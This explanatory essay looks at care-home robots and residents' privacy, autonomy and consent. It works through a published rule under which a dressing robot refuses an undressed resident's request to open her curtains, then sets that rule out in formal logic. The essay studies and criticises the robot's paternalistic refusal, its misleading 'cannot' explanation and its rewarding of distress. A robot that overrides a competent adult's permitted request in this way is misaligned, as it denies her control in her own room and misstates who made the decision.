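# Care-home robots and residents' dignity: curtains, privacy, distress and refusal

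## Robots in residents' rooms and the meaning of dignity, privacy and autonomy

Care robots are machines that help older, ill or disabled people with daily life, or help the staff who look after them. Some carry laundry and meals, some keep people company, and a few can pick up objects and hand them over. Developers hope robots will also help with dressing, washing and recovery after falls, and remind people to take their medicine. Much of this work happens in care homes, which *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Robots in Long-Term Care Homes* (Wong, Hung and colleagues, 2024) defines as settings that give round-the-clock personal care to people with complex needs who can no longer stay at home. A robot that enters a resident's room comes close to the resident's body and belongings, and the resident may struggle to tell it what they want. Its designers have to decide beforehand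 what it should do when safety, privacy and the resident's wishes conflict.

### What the machines can do in 2026

News about care robots tends to blur the differences between design scenarios, prototypes, trials and deployments. A design scenario is an imagined use worked out on paper. For example, *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) discusses a dressing robot that is assumed to work in a user's own home. A prototype is a machine that somebody has built and shown. A trial is a study with real participants, and a deployment is routine use outside any study. Commercial availability is a separate question, because a company can sell a robot before any care home has a use for it.

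Mobile service robots, which drive themselves around a building and carry or clean things, are the furthest along in deployment. SoftBank Robotics America (2026), which sells floor-cleaning robots, announced in May that nearly 100 senior living communities were using more than 100 of them daily. Delo's *Robot lahko dviguje tovor, ne more pa nadomestiti človeške topline* reports that four care homes in Slovenia are introducing robots, and that robots in such homes already take dirty laundry away, bring clean laundry back to the rooms and carry food.

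Robots with arms can handle objects in a room as well as move around it, but their sale is further along than their use in care. Stretch 4, a wheeled robot with a telescoping gripper, came out in May 2026 at nearly $30,000. It can fetch a water bottle and hold it while a person drinks through a straw. The Los Angeles Times article *Robot caregiver helps aging Americans stay in their homes* describes one that a university laboratory is piloting in a couple's apartment in New Hampshire. There it mostly reminds the husband, who has dementia, to eat, drink, exercise and wash.

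Humanoids are less ready. HK01's *日本試用ZEALS人形機械人D1！倒水手震頻繁* describes the first on-site test of D1, a humanoid from the Japanese company ZEALS, in a Tokyo care home. D1 followed spoken orders and delivered objects, but its arm shook when it lifted a glass jug, liquid spilled, and every attempt to pour failed. 凤凰网's *倒水手抖、拎不起水壶！日本护理机器人首测翻车* (2026) reported the same test on 15 September. Both outlets relied on Chinese trade reports, so the details deserve some caution, but D1's ability to carry objects is consistent with Udinmwen's *Japan desperately wants 10 million AI robots by 2040* (2026), which shows it carrying dishes on a tray in a hospital trial in Nagoya.

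Other projects are at a similar stage. 서's *'세탁물 정리하는 로봇, 삼킴 살피는 AI' 日 돌봄 해법은* (2026) describes a robot in Japan that shook out a T-shirt and spread it on the floor. Its developers are aiming at jobs that care staff need not do themselves. Charm Care, which runs senior residences in Japan, is buying ¥300 million of shares in the humanoid maker donut robotics, and the two companies have been experimenting together since July, according to the press release in APOC Wire's *Japan's donut robotics and Charm Care Build New Eldercare Business Model* (2026). Müller's *So soll dieser Roboter künftig Pflegekräfte entlasten und Patienten unterhalten* reports that developers in Germany plan to convert Workerbot9, a robot already in series production, to support nursing staff and entertain patients.

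The boldest claim of routine use comes from Global Times' *How large is China's companion robot market?*, which reports that a wheeled humanoid at the Shenzhen Nursing Home delivers necessities, folds clothes and tidies tabletops in residents' rooms. Global Times is a state newspaper and the article is positive about the industry, so independent evidence would help.

Developers are mostly building single-purpose equipment for the most intimate care. The Korea Times' *Next-gen robots step in to assist Korea's elderly and disabled* (2026) describes a showcase in Seoul with a capsule-style shower chair, a portable feeding unit and a device that processes excretion. These were demonstrations, so they give care homes little evidence of how the equipment would work with a frightened resident at night.

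Companion robots provide company and stimulation but no physical care. The best known is PARO, which looks like a baby seal and responds to stroking. Many are on sale, and some are in daily use. Two Singapore nursing homes with a total of 384 beds have 14 Kebbi robots, which sing along with residents, singly or in groups as the residents wish, according to 联合早报's *狮子之家推出陪唱卡拉OK机器人 多种科技助力乐龄生活* (2026). The Straits Times' *Robots to mingle with seniors at care centres in Singapore* describes a six-month study of Kebbi and a second robot, Lovot, with around 70 older people at four centres. The researchers collect some of their data through the robots' built-in cameras. Lovot has a 360-degree camera, a thermal camera, microphones and more than 50 touch sensors, according to Gulf News' *Meet LOVOT* (2026), so its cameras can view the whole room while a resident cuddles it.

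A telepresence robot is roughly a video call on wheels. A relative, nurse or doctor steers it from elsewhere and talks through its screen. A person still makes the judgements, but that person can enter the resident's room without opening the door by hand and may see more than the resident expects.

The machine that a resident is most likely to live with may be a bed sensor. *Japon : maisons de retraite, le capteur plutôt que le robot* (Actu Alt Plus, 2026), a secondary source, reports that 66.7% of residential facilities in Japan use a bed sensor every day and 9.1% use a device that helps move people. If these figures are right, monitoring in bedrooms is far more common than mechanical help, even though lifting devices attract better subsidies.

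### The room

A care-home resident sleeps, dresses, keeps photographs and receives visitors in the same few square metres. The room is a home, often the resident's last, but it is also a workplace. Staff come in at night, need light and space to lift someone safely, and have to record what they did. They are usually neither guests nor intruders, so they follow the ordinary rules about knocking and waiting less strictly than a visitor to a private house would.

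Some residents share a room, so opening a window for one may put the other in a draught, and a camera pointed at one bed may also capture the other. Sharing also makes it harder to settle who instructs the robot. Townsend and colleagues set their dressing-robot scenario in a private home, where one user gives the instructions. In a care home, the resident, a roommate, a nurse and a visiting daughter may all speak to the same robot within ten minutes, and somebody has to decide whose instructions it follows on which matters.

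Many residents have dementia, which can damage memory, language and judgement, often unevenly and with good and bad hours. A resident may forget that there is a robot on the corridor, or mistake it for a person. She may also forget an explanation that satisfied her the day before, so a designer cannot rely on a single introduction.

### Privacy, autonomy and dignity

Privacy in a resident's room can be bodily, spatial or informational. Bodily privacy is control over who sees or touches one's body, above all during dressing, washing and using the toilet. Spatial privacy is control over who or what enters the room, and when. Informational privacy is control over what others learn, record and pass on. A robot can respect one kind and breach another, for example by waiting outside the door as asked while still transmitting what its microphones pick up. The choice of parts matters as much as the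 robot's behaviour. Townsend and colleagues note that an infrared or ultrasound motion sensor may have few implications for privacy, whereas a camera doing the same job raises more concern.

In their account, autonomy means that people have the effective capacity to make decisions of their own that matter in practice to their lives. The word "effective" is important in care because a resident may be allowed to choose her own clothes but be unable to reach the wardrobe. A robot that fetches the cardigan she wants can add to her autonomy, although one that dresses her faster than she could dress herself may reduce it.

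Dignity is harder to define, and philosophers disagree about its basis. Care workers use the word more practically, to mean treating the resident as a person whose body, habits, history and choices matter, even in small things. *How to Protect Dignity in Health and Social Care*, a page from the training provider Care Learning, recommends using doors, curtains and screens properly and helping without taking over tasks the person can still do. Townsend and colleagues describe actions a machine could take to respect dignity, such as addressing someone as Doctor or Rabbi if they prefer that title, keeping personal information confidential, letting a person make her own tea, or including help with religious vestments in the routine. They also suggest leaving doors open so that people can move about freely, which supports independence but reduces privacy in a building full of bedrooms. Dignity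 can therefore support either side of a conflict, so a designer who writes "respect dignity" into a specification still has to decide what the machine should do.

In England the standard is also law. Regulation 10 of *The Health and Social Care Act 2008 (Regulated Activities) Regulations 2014* (2014) opens with the sentence "Service users must be treated with dignity and respect." The duty includes, in particular, ensuring privacy, supporting autonomy, independence and involvement in the community, and having due regard to characteristics protected by equality law, such as age, disability, sex and religion. It falls on the "registered person", in practice the provider or manager of the home. A home that allows a robot into a bedroom therefore appears to remain responsible for what happens there, regardless of who built the robot.

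The regulator, the Care Quality Commission, fills in the detail in CQC's *Health and Social Care Act 2008 (Regulated Activities) Regulations 2014*. Several points bear directly on robots:

- Providers must maintain each person's privacy at all times, "including when they are asleep, unconscious or lack capacity". Whether the resident notices or minds makes no difference.
- They must make every reasonable effort to respect preferences about who gives intimate care, for example a carer of a particular sex. A resident could reasonably hold a preference about a machine too, although the guidance does not mention one.
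- Staff must respect a person's right to engage or not to engage in communication, which is awkward for a companion robot that seeks people out.
- Any surveillance, for whatever purpose, must be in the best interests of the people using the service, and providers must stay mindful of staff safety. That wording is arguably broad enough to cover a robot that records a room while finding its way through it.
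- Staff should respect a wish to act independently, and should also identify and reduce the risks.

The last point is the most difficult, because a provider must support independence "as safely as possible" but the regulator does not specify how much risk is too much. CQC cannot prosecute a provider for breaching Regulation 10, but it can take regulatory action, and it must refuse registration to a provider that cannot show it will comply.

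### Capacity, consent, assent and dissent

CQC lists consent separately from dignity, under Regulation 11, "Need for consent". Consent is valid when the person knows what they are agreeing to, is under no improper pressure, and has the mental capacity to decide.

Mental capacity is the ability to make a particular decision at the time it has to be made. The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, presumes that a person has it. Someone lacks capacity for a decision if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves them unable to do any one of four things: understand the relevant information, retain it long enough to decide, use or weigh it, or communicate the decision by any means. An unwise choice does not by itself show a lack of capacity, and others must take all practicable steps to help a person decide before treating them as unable to do so.

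Mental capacity is assessed for a particular decision at a particular time. A resident may be able to choose a blouse but unable to judge the risk of stopping a heart drug, and she may be able to make both decisions after breakfast but not at night. A diagnosis of dementia does not by itself establish that she lacks capacity, and a designer who has a robot store "lacks capacity" as a fixed fact about a resident has misunderstood the law.

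When a resident lacks capacity for a decision, whoever makes it must act in her best interests and consider, among other things, her past and present wishes and feelings. She may express her present wishes through assent or dissent. Assent is a sign of agreement, such as a nod, an arm held out for a sleeve, or a "yes". Dissent is a sign of refusal, such as a turned head, a hand pushed away, or a shout. Assent from someone without capacity is not legal consent, and dissent is not always binding. Both still matter because they are evidence of what the person wants now and, for many people with advanced dementia, the only remaining way to influence a decision.

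The New Hampshire robot asks, "Do you want to exercise now?" and requests a yes or no, the Los Angeles Times reports. The husband's "yes" is assent, but it is thin evidence of consent. In English terms, consent would also require him to understand what he was agreeing to, and a yes-or-no question cannot establish that. The difference between assent and consent hardly matters for a short exercise video, but it matters a great deal when a machine is about to undress someone.

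Townsend and colleagues treat "consent or assent" as a proxy for autonomy, something a robot can act on in place of a value too abstract to program. This is a sensible start, because speech recognition can pick up a spoken "yes", whereas no component can detect autonomy. But consent and assent diverge for the residents who most need protection. The dressing robot takes assent by voice or touch screen, and its cameras and microphones may also pick up distress in a resident's face or way of speaking. Yet a resident can refuse by calmly turning her head away, and a designer would have to decide separately that this counts as a no.

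### From values to rules

Three terms describe how designers turn such values into a machine's behaviour. Rule elicitation means finding out from the people concerned, and with their involvement, before anyone builds or uses a system, which rules it should follow. A SLEEC rule is a concrete rule for a machine based on social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural norms. A defeater is an "unless" clause that sets a rule aside in stated circumstances and may give an alternative action.

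Townsend and colleagues begin with simple "preliminary" rules for a dressing robot, one of which is that it should inform the user when it cannot find a garment. A care worker would probably see at once that this rule doesn't allow for a sleeping user. It needs the exception "unless the user is asleep", and perhaps an instruction to try again later. For this reason, they want carers, users, advocacy groups and lawyers to work on the rules with engineers. They do not expect to build empathy into the robot, so it has to come from the people who write the rules. They also accept that a set of rules about privacy will not capture everything that respect for privacy involves. Their main worked example starts from an even simpler instruction, a user's request to open the curtains.

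## A resident asks for the curtains to be opened while undressed

A woman who is partway through dressing asks a robot to open the curtains. If the robot obeys, people outside may see her undressed, but refusing would overrule her in her own bedroom. Townsend and colleagues use this request to show how designers can turn broad values into a rule a machine can follow. They set the scenario in the user's own home, but *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2024) describes it as an example from nursing homes and quotes the final rule unchanged. A care-home room raises problems that the original wording doesn't cover.

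### The imagined robot

The robot's main job is to help its user dress, but it also monitors her well-being, as a human carer would do without thinking. It uses actuators to pick up clothes and handle them close to her body, and several cameras to estimate her posture and the path of her limbs. She wears a smart watch that takes biometric readings and can detect a fall. She can speak to the robot or use its touch screen, and it answers through a speaker. Through the home automation system, it can read the temperature, switch the lights, and open and close the curtains. If it needs human help, it can contact a remote support team by voice or video.

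Townsend and colleagues describe the dressing robot as "under development" and their article as a proof of concept that sets aside many questions of feasibility. They report no trial of the curtain rule, so the case is evidence of how careful designers might reason, not of how an undressed woman would react to the robot's answer.

Closed curtains hide the resident from the neighbours, but the robot's cameras already point at her, and a video call could show her to the support team. The authors chose voice-only calls because of this risk.

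### One rule through five stages

The process begins with a list of principles that matter for this robot in this setting. Townsend and colleagues start from seven duties set out by the philosopher W. D. Ross: fidelity, reparation, gratitude, not harming, doing good, self-improvement and justice. They add principles from law, professional codes, ethical guidelines for AI and social custom. They do not rank the list, because they think the importance of a principle depends on the situation. For the dressing robot, they pick out beneficence (doing the user good), non-maleficence (not harming her), autonomy and privacy.

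In the second stage, people who know the hardware list what the robot can do, and the group links each capability to a proxy for a principle. The proxies for autonomy include consent or assent and the user's power to give instructions. The proxies for non-maleficence are protection from psychological and physical harm. The proxies for privacy are sound handling of the user's data and protection from intrusion while she is partly clothed or undressed. The group links voice recognition to autonomy because it lets her give instructions, and links curtain control to visual privacy. It uses these links to write the preliminary rule that the robot opens the curtains when the user tells it to.

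In the third stage, the group looks for concerns, which are points where the rule could damage a value. This robot is built to dress people, so its user may well be undressed when she asks for the curtains to be opened, and opening them would then put her privacy at risk. The group keeps the rule but marks it for extension.

The fourth stage deals with conflicts. Townsend and colleagues use the philosopher John Horty's definition, in which two actions conflict when both ought to happen but they cannot both happen. Here, opening the curtains on request respects the user's autonomy, while keeping them closed protects her privacy. The group has to judge which principle is more "salient", or important in the context, and Townsend and colleagues give privacy more weight during dressing. They add an exception, called a defeater, to the rule that the robot obeys. If the user is undressed, the robot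 keeps the curtains closed and tells her that "the curtains cannot be opened while you, the user, are undressed".

In the final stage the group labels the extended rule, rates the severity of its impact on each principle as high, moderate or low, and looks for new concerns. The one it finds is that the refusal itself may leave the user highly distressed, which the group counts as a severe harm. It therefore adds an exception that has the robot open the curtains if she is highly distressed. Every new version goes back to the third stage until nobody raises a further concern.

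Townsend and colleagues record the effects of the two exceptions as pluses and minuses:

| Form of the rule | Autonomy | Psychological health | Privacy | Explainability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open when asked | not scored | not scored | not scored | not scored |
| Unless she is undressed: refuse and explain | loss | loss | gain | gain |
| Unless she is highly distressed: open | gain | gain | loss | not scored |

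The scores are the authors' judgements. They don't measure how large each gain or loss is, so nobody can add them up to show that the final rule is better than the preliminary one. The second row has two losses and two gains, and the case for it depends on judging that privacy matters most.

The authors label both exceptions ethical and social. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025), which presents a software tool for checking such rules, instead gives the rule with its undress exception as an example of a legal requirement. The label matters in practice because a designer can renegotiate a social rule with the person it affects but has much less freedom with a legal one. English care law, at least, does not obviously require a refusal, since Regulation 10 protects both privacy and autonomy and does not settle the conflict between them.

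### When to stop adding exceptions

Townsend and colleagues also mention that at night, with the lights off, the robot could open the curtains without exposing anyone. The same table of examples has a separate rule that the robot should close the curtains when dressing the user, unless the user is on the third floor or above. It would make sense to apply that exception to the user's request too, but the worked rule doesn't include it. So on the fourth floor, the robot would leave the curtains open while dressing her, but if they were already closed, it would refuse her request to open them.

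Townsend and colleagues would expect a gap like this, because they hold that no list of exceptions is ever complete. A rule that named every circumstance would be too long to use or learn, and they quote Horty's doubt that people could even formulate one. They want the process of adding exceptions to be "indefinite", so that the rule stays short enough to use and the group can always add another exception when somebody discovers the need.

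Under Townsend and colleagues' stopping rule, a design team finishes when it is reasonably obvious that more refinement would add nothing relevant, or when further argument would not increase anyone's confidence. This is sensible, but it depends heavily on who takes part. A group may become confident quite quickly if none of its members has ever lived in a tower block or been unable to reach a curtain. Its confidence is weak evidence that it has missed nothing, which is a good reason to include people who need help with dressing. Townsend and colleagues also accept that discussion may sharpen a disagreement instead of settling it, and that people may have to live with some deep moral conflicts.

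*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by an overlapping team, gives designers more freedom by letting the group go back and change the machine. They can remove a capability that causes trouble or add one that a rule needs. If no stable combination of rules and capabilities emerges, the paper treats halting the project as a valid outcome. This matters for the curtains because a different window covering might remove the conflict that the two exceptions try to manage.

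### Refusing a competent adult for her own privacy

Suppose the resident is a competent adult who knows she is undressed and still wants the curtains open. Perhaps she wants the morning light, and only her own garden lies outside. If the robot refuses for the sake of her privacy, it is being paternalistic in the philosopher Gerald Dworkin's sense, because it interferes with her liberty and the only justification is her own good.

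Liedo (2024), in *Navigating autonomy, privacy, and ageism in robot home care with aged users*, argues that robots for competent older adults should never put a user's well-being ahead of their autonomy without human supervision. Her example is ROB-IN, a Spanish project to develop a robot for older people who live at home and are not dependent on others. There is no reason to doubt that these users can run their own lives, so Liedo gives their autonomy priority over the robot's pursuit of their well-being. She adds that relatives, carers and doctors are still around to deal with hard conflicts between the two values, so the robot doesn't need to.

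She also doubts that a robot has the standing to overrule someone, even where a person might have it. She relies on Ho's *Moral Difference between Humans and Robots*, which starts from P. F. Strawson's idea that people stand by default in relationships where they expect goodwill from each other and respond with gratitude or resentment. Such a relationship gives a person some reason to help even when the other declines. If a woman has fallen on the stairs and waves a stranger away, he may still show concern by asking again whether she needs a hand. A robot without feelings is not part of any such relationship, so it lacks that reason. If it overrules a resident, she also has no proper target in the room for her anger.

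Ho concludes only that, other things being equal, paternalism is harder to justify in a robot than in a human. Other reasons can outweigh this difference, for example if the robot is much better at the task. Liedo's "never" needs more support than this, and she gets it mainly from the presumption that her users are competent. That presumption seems a stronger basis anyway, because a competent woman whose curtains stay shut loses the same amount of daylight whether or not the one who refused her cares about her.

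Townsend and colleagues could answer that people wrote the rule, ideally with users among them, and the robot only carries it out. Ho considers a similar objection and largely accepts it, saying that a robot can act as the surrogate of the people who deploy it, and that gratitude or resentment should go to them. But the rule's writers have never met this woman and cannot know what she wants this morning. Liedo wants the appropriate people to manage such conflicts, and a meeting held months earlier is a poor substitute. Townsend and colleagues also point to what human carers do, such as closing the curtains before dressing someone. That is a good default, but it doesn't follow that a good carer would refuse to open them again for a competent woman who asked.

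A more basic difficulty is that the paper scores the rule as if privacy meant that nobody sees the resident, so opening the curtains always reduces it. If privacy instead means control over who sees her, a resident who knowingly asks for open curtains is exercising her privacy, and the robot's refusal takes some of it away. Liedo's definition of intimate privacy, the possibility of being left alone when one wants to be, also depends on what the person wants. The paper's own proxy for privacy is protection from intrusion, and being seen is not an intrusion if she invited it. If privacy is understood this way, there is no conflict for the fourth stage to resolve when the user is competent and informed, and the undress exception loses its main justification.

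*Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) comes closer to treating privacy as control. In its nursing-home version, the user specifies that she should not be undressed when the curtains are open, and she sets her own standard for "dressed". In the paper's example, a nightgown or robe is enough, but a T-shirt alone is not. A robot that refuses her request is then following her own earlier instruction, which is much easier to defend than enforcing a designer's view of modesty. But she may have changed her mind, and a competent adult's latest instruction should normally take priority. The rule also leaves out the spoken explanation, so on a literal reading the robot would stay still and say nothing.

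The explanation in the original rule is misleading. The robot tells the user that the curtains "cannot" be opened, when it could open them but somebody decided that it should not. Townsend and colleagues score the message as a gain in explainability, but it doesn't tell her that somebody made this decision or whom she could argue with. A more honest message would say that the robot has instructions to keep the curtains closed while she is undressed, and name a person who can change those instructions.

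A better reason for the robot to hesitate is that the user may have forgotten that her blouse is off, or may not realise how visible a lit bedroom is at dusk. Guidance from the UK's Social Care Institute for Excellence (SCIE) lists avoiding "accidental exposure" among the ways to protect a patient's privacy. A robot would treat a woman badly if it silently opened the curtains when she thought she was dressed. These are reasons to tell her, but they have little force once she knows and repeats the request.

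People outside might also object to what they see. If the designers make the robot refuse in order to spare passers-by, the refusal isn't paternalistic, and they would have to weigh the passers-by's discomfort against the resident's wish for daylight. They should give that discomfort as the reason, rather than concern for her privacy.

Liedo's warning about "masked ageism", or prejudice hidden behind good intentions, suggests asking whether anyone would write the undress exception into motorised curtains for thirty-year-olds. If not, the designers need to say what about an older user justifies it. Physical frailty is a poor justification, because the exception restricts the frailest residents most. A woman who can walk to the window can open the curtains herself if the robot refuses, but a woman who cannot get out of bed has no other way to open them.

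### Distress as the price of being obeyed

The distress exception is meant to limit the harm of a refusal. Under the finished rule, however, the robot refuses a woman who asks calmly and politely but opens the curtains if she is screaming. It will probably have told her that it monitors her for distress, because another of the authors' example rules requires it to inform the user about emotion recognition. She could learn fairly quickly that showing distress gets the curtains opened.

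In Assadi and Inverardi's version, the robot opens the curtains for an undressed user only if her distress score is above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some users would exaggerate their distress, and others would become truly upset and learn that this gets the curtains opened. Users who hide their feelings, out of pride or lifelong habit, would do worst. How a machine could arrive at such a score is a separate difficulty. Even with a perfect score, the robot would keep the curtains closed for an undressed woman at 0.5, although she would be fairly unhappy.

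The exception also repairs harm that the previous exception caused. Townsend and colleagues score the refusal as a loss for psychological health, but their remedy takes effect only after the harm has become severe. It would be simpler to change the refusal so that fewer people become distressed.

Distress is also poor evidence of what someone would choose on reflection. A terrified or confused person may be less able than usual to consider who could see her. Under the finished rule, the robot therefore obeys when her request may be least considered, and refuses when she is calm and probably knows her own mind. The paper counts the distress exception as a gain for autonomy, and she does get what she asked for. But the robot changes its response because she is suffering, and she had made the same choice before she became upset.

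The curtains may not have caused her distress. She may be in pain, or frightened by the robot. In either case, opening the curtains would expose her without helping. The curtain rule does not require the robot to fetch anyone, but the scenario includes a voice link to a support team for such moments, so the robot could use it to get help.

The distress exception still has some merit, because some users can dissent only by showing distress, and a robot that kept refusing them would be worse than one that gave way. Assadi and Inverardi's version is again easier to defend, because they suppose that the user has asked in advance for the curtains to open when she is highly distressed. That makes the exception closer to a safeguard than to a reward for being upset. For users who have made no such request, it would be better if distress brought a person to the room, and if the robot already obeyed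 informed requests made calmly.

### What else the robot could do

Much of the difficulty comes from giving the robot only two options, opening the curtains or keeping them closed. A human carer would usually check with the resident first, for example by saying, "You've got nothing on top, and the postman's due. Shall I open them anyway?"

Asking the resident whether she is sure takes a few seconds. The question alerts her to something she may have missed and leaves the decision with her, so it serves the purpose of the undress exception while barely limiting her autonomy. The robot should ask only once, because repeating a question is a way of wearing someone down. Ho thinks it can be appropriate to ask again after someone has refused help, but he bases this on the relationship between two people, which a robot doesn't have. A resident who is tired of the question every morning should be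 able to switch it off.

The robot is designed to handle clothes, so it is well suited to offering her a robe. In the example settings in Assadi and Inverardi's paper, a user wearing a robe counts as "dressed", so the robot could satisfy both their rule and her request within a minute or so. But she has to be able to decline the robe and still have the curtains opened. Otherwise, the robot has refused her again.

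A net curtain lets in daylight and hides much of the room from outside. The imagined robot doesn't have one, but it could be given a second motorised rail, which might prevent a lot of argument. After dark, though, with the lamps on, a net curtain hides very little, and a resident who wants to see whether her daughter's car has arrived may find it annoying. The best response depends on why she asked. If she wants light, a lamp might do, but if she wants air, opening the curtains won't help.

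Calling a carer brings in somebody who can judge the situation, which fits Liedo's view that people should handle such conflicts. It also brings another person into the room, or at least the conversation, while the resident is undressed. Calinescu and colleagues hold that a care robot should normally ask for consent before it calls a human operator for help. A voice-only call protects the resident's privacy better than video. But if she is competent and wants her curtains open, even a voice call is excessive, and she might reasonably find it humiliating to have her request referred to a stranger.

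A better rule could put these responses in order. When the resident asks, the robot opens the curtains. If she is undressed and somebody might see in, it first tells her so, offers a robe and asks once whether to go ahead. If she says yes, it opens them. If she doesn't answer, or seems confused or distressed, it leaves the curtains closed and offers to call someone. Distress would then lead to an offer of human help, reversing the paper's treatment of it.

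The reordered rule would also have to go through the five stages. One obvious weakness is that nobody may be free to come at five in the morning. The robot then faces the original choice, with a user who is getting more upset. For a competent user who has repeated her request, opening the curtains seems clearly better than making her wait. The right choice is less clear for someone who does not understand that she is undressed, and a net curtain would be worth buying for her sake alone.

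### In a shared or overlooked care-home room

Liedo's argument covers people who are competent to decide, and she says that someone who loses that capacity is no longer a suitable user for this kind of robot. A care home can't apply that condition to everyone who lives there. Some residents with dementia cannot, at least on some mornings, weigh up the consequences of being seen from outside, and keeping the curtains closed for a while may be in their best interests. But the curtain rule doesn't check for capacity, so the robot would refuse a resident who understands that she may be seen in the same way as one who does not. Assadi and Inverardi's algorithm, although meant for nursing homes, uses clothing, age and vital signs but no information about what the resident understands.

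A roommate changes the ethics more than anything else. Suppose one resident is dressed and asks for the curtains to be opened while the other sits half-dressed on the next bed. Under the original rule, the robot would check only the person who spoke and then open them, which is plainly wrong. Refusing her would protect someone else's privacy, so it would not be paternalistic and Liedo's objection no longer applies. The undress exception is much easier to justify here than in the case it was written for. The robot might offer to draw a curtain round the roommate's bed, as care staff commonly do for intimate care, and then open the window curtains.

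The distress exception is harder to apply when two residents share a room. If the woman who wants daylight is highly distressed, the robot would open the curtains despite the effect on her roommate. If the light distresses the roommate, the rule does not cover what the robot should do. Both residents' wishes can be reasonable but incompatible, and the robot should not automatically side with whoever is more visibly upset. Staff could agree a routine with both residents in advance, such as a set time for opening the curtains, and the robot could follow it until one of them objects.

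A carer who wants light to work by might also tell the robot to open the curtains while a resident is undressed. The original rule covers only the user's own requests, so it doesn't protect the resident from other people's. In a care home this may be the more common danger. The robot should keep the curtains closed unless the resident agrees, to protect her control over who sees her.

Before the robot arrives, staff can check which bedrooms are visible from outside by standing in the car park at noon and again after dark. The proposed third-floor exception is a rough substitute for this check, but it fails wherever another tall building stands opposite. A setting for each window would be more accurate, and it would spare residents whose windows aren't overlooked a pointless question.

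Homes have their own reasons to prefer closed curtains. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *Barchester Healthcare Homes Limited (23 015 925)* concerns Mr X's complaint about the care of a resident, Ms Y. He complained, among other things, that people had twice seen her undressed at her bedroom window with the curtains open. A manager who has read such a complaint may well want a robot that always refuses to open the curtains for an undressed resident.

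People can also complain that privacy is being put ahead of what a resident wants. In a case before the SPSO, Scotland's public services ombudsman, inspectors had written that open bedroom doors could compromise residents' privacy and dignity. A daughter objected that her mother liked her door open so that she could see what was going on and chat to people passing, and said the inspectors could have learned this by speaking to her mother. A home could just as easily ask a resident about her curtains, record her preference before anyone sets up the robot, and check from time to time that it hasn't changed.

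## The curtain rule in logic and on a robot

A robot can follow the curtain rule only after someone has written it in a form a computer can process. Troquard and colleagues translate it into classical propositional logic, which combines simple true-or-false statements using "and", "or", "not" and "if ... then". Software can then work out what the robot must do in any situation those statements describe. Translating the rule makes its writers decide exactly what they meant and exposes gaps that are easy to miss in English, though it doesn't settle whether the rule is a good one.

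### From an English sentence to a formula

The rule uses "tells" for both a request and a statement. The user tells the robot to open the curtains, and the robot tells her why it won't. Using one symbol for both in a program would make them indistinguishable, so Troquard and colleagues use "asks" for the request and "says" for the statement.

They then give each simple statement a letter. The robot has to sense whether three of them are true: the user asks for the curtains to be opened (a), she is dressed (d), and she is highly distressed (h). The other three are the robot's obligations to open the curtains (o), not to open them (n), and to say why it can't (s).

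"Unless" is harder to translate. Troquard and colleagues argue that "the robot opens the curtains unless the user is undressed" means only that the robot opens them if the user is dressed. It doesn't settle what the robot does if the user is undressed. They support this reading with the sentence "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome". A speaker can add, without contradiction, that Ana may still join remotely from Rome. By a test from the philosopher Paul Grice, anything a speaker can cancel in this way is only a suggestion and not part of the sentence's meaning. Reading the curtain rule as "the robot opens the curtains if and only if the user is dressed" would forbid opening them for an undressed user, which would contradict the exception for distress.

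Troquard and colleagues adopt the weaker reading of the logician W. V. O. Quine, in which "P unless Q" means "if not Q, then P". An odd consequence is that P and Q can swap places without changing the meaning. The phrase "in which case" restores the order, because it attaches an instruction to the exception. They define "P unless Q, in which case R" as:

(if not Q, then P) and (if Q, then R)

The curtain rule has one exception inside another, so they apply the definition twice. With ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and" and → for "if ... then", and after cancelling a double negative, the whole rule becomes:

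(a ∧ d → o) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ ¬h → n ∧ s) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ h → o)

The three sensed statements can combine in eight ways, which reduce to four outcomes:

| Asked (a) | Dressed (d) | Highly distressed (h) | Robot's obligation |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | either | open the curtains (o) |
| yes | no | no | not open them (n) and explain (s) |
| yes | no | yes | open the curtains (o) |
| no | either | either | none |

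Troquard and colleagues also checked that the formula creates no unwarranted duties. If a dressed but highly distressed user asks the robot to open the curtains, the formula implies that the robot must open them, but not that it must refuse or explain. They ran the rule in two existing logic-programming systems and got the expected answers. Because they entered the facts about the user by hand, this tested the reasoning but not a robot's ability to see who is dressed.

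The programs differ from the formula when information is missing. Both programs treat a user as undressed if they have no record that she is dressed. If the camera fails and she asks for the curtains to be opened, the program will treat her as undressed and, with no record of distress either, derive a refusal. The formula alone implies only that the robot must either open the curtains or refuse and explain. Refusing by default may be the safer mistake when a user might be exposed, but the designers should choose it deliberately rather than inherit it from a programming language.

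### Situations the formula does not cover

The last row of the table shows a serious gap. Suppose the curtains are already open when a resident starts to undress. She hasn't asked for anything, so a is false, and the robot complies with the formula whatever it does, even if it leaves the curtains open while the neighbours look in. The formula has no letter for whether the curtains are already open, and it doesn't require the robot to close them.

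The outcome therefore depends on the order of events. If she asks and then undresses, she ends up undressed in front of an open window. If she undresses and then asks, the robot refuses, although the exposure would have been the same. *LEGOS-SLEEC* calls a set of rules *insufficient* if a robot can follow all of them and still do something undesirable.

The formula also doesn't stop the robot from opening the curtains on its own initiative, because the duty not to open them arises only when somebody asks. A robot with a separate routine for letting in the morning light could open them in front of an undressed resident without breaking the rule.

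Timing is also missing. Troquard and colleagues suggest that once a robot has derived the obligation to open the curtains, it could plan to have them open later. But a resident may ask while dressed, then take off her blouse while the robot finishes folding a towel. Checking her clothing again just before pulling the curtain would solve this, but somebody has to program that check.

A less obvious gap is that o and n are separate letters, so the formula allows both to be true. This is harmless for the curtain rule alone, because no row of the table contains both, but it matters once the robot has a second rule about the same curtains.

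### A clash with the rule for dressing

Townsend and colleagues' rule with the third-floor exception is "When dressing the user, close the curtains." It partly fills the gap for a resident who doesn't ask, at least when the robot is dressing her. But the two rules can require opposite things. The derivation below comes from neither Townsend and colleagues nor Troquard and colleagues. It applies Troquard and colleagues' definition of "unless" to the dressing rule and combines the result with their formula.

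Let g mean that the robot is dressing the user, f that she is on the third floor or above, and c that the robot must close the curtains. The dressing rule is then:

g ∧ ¬f → c

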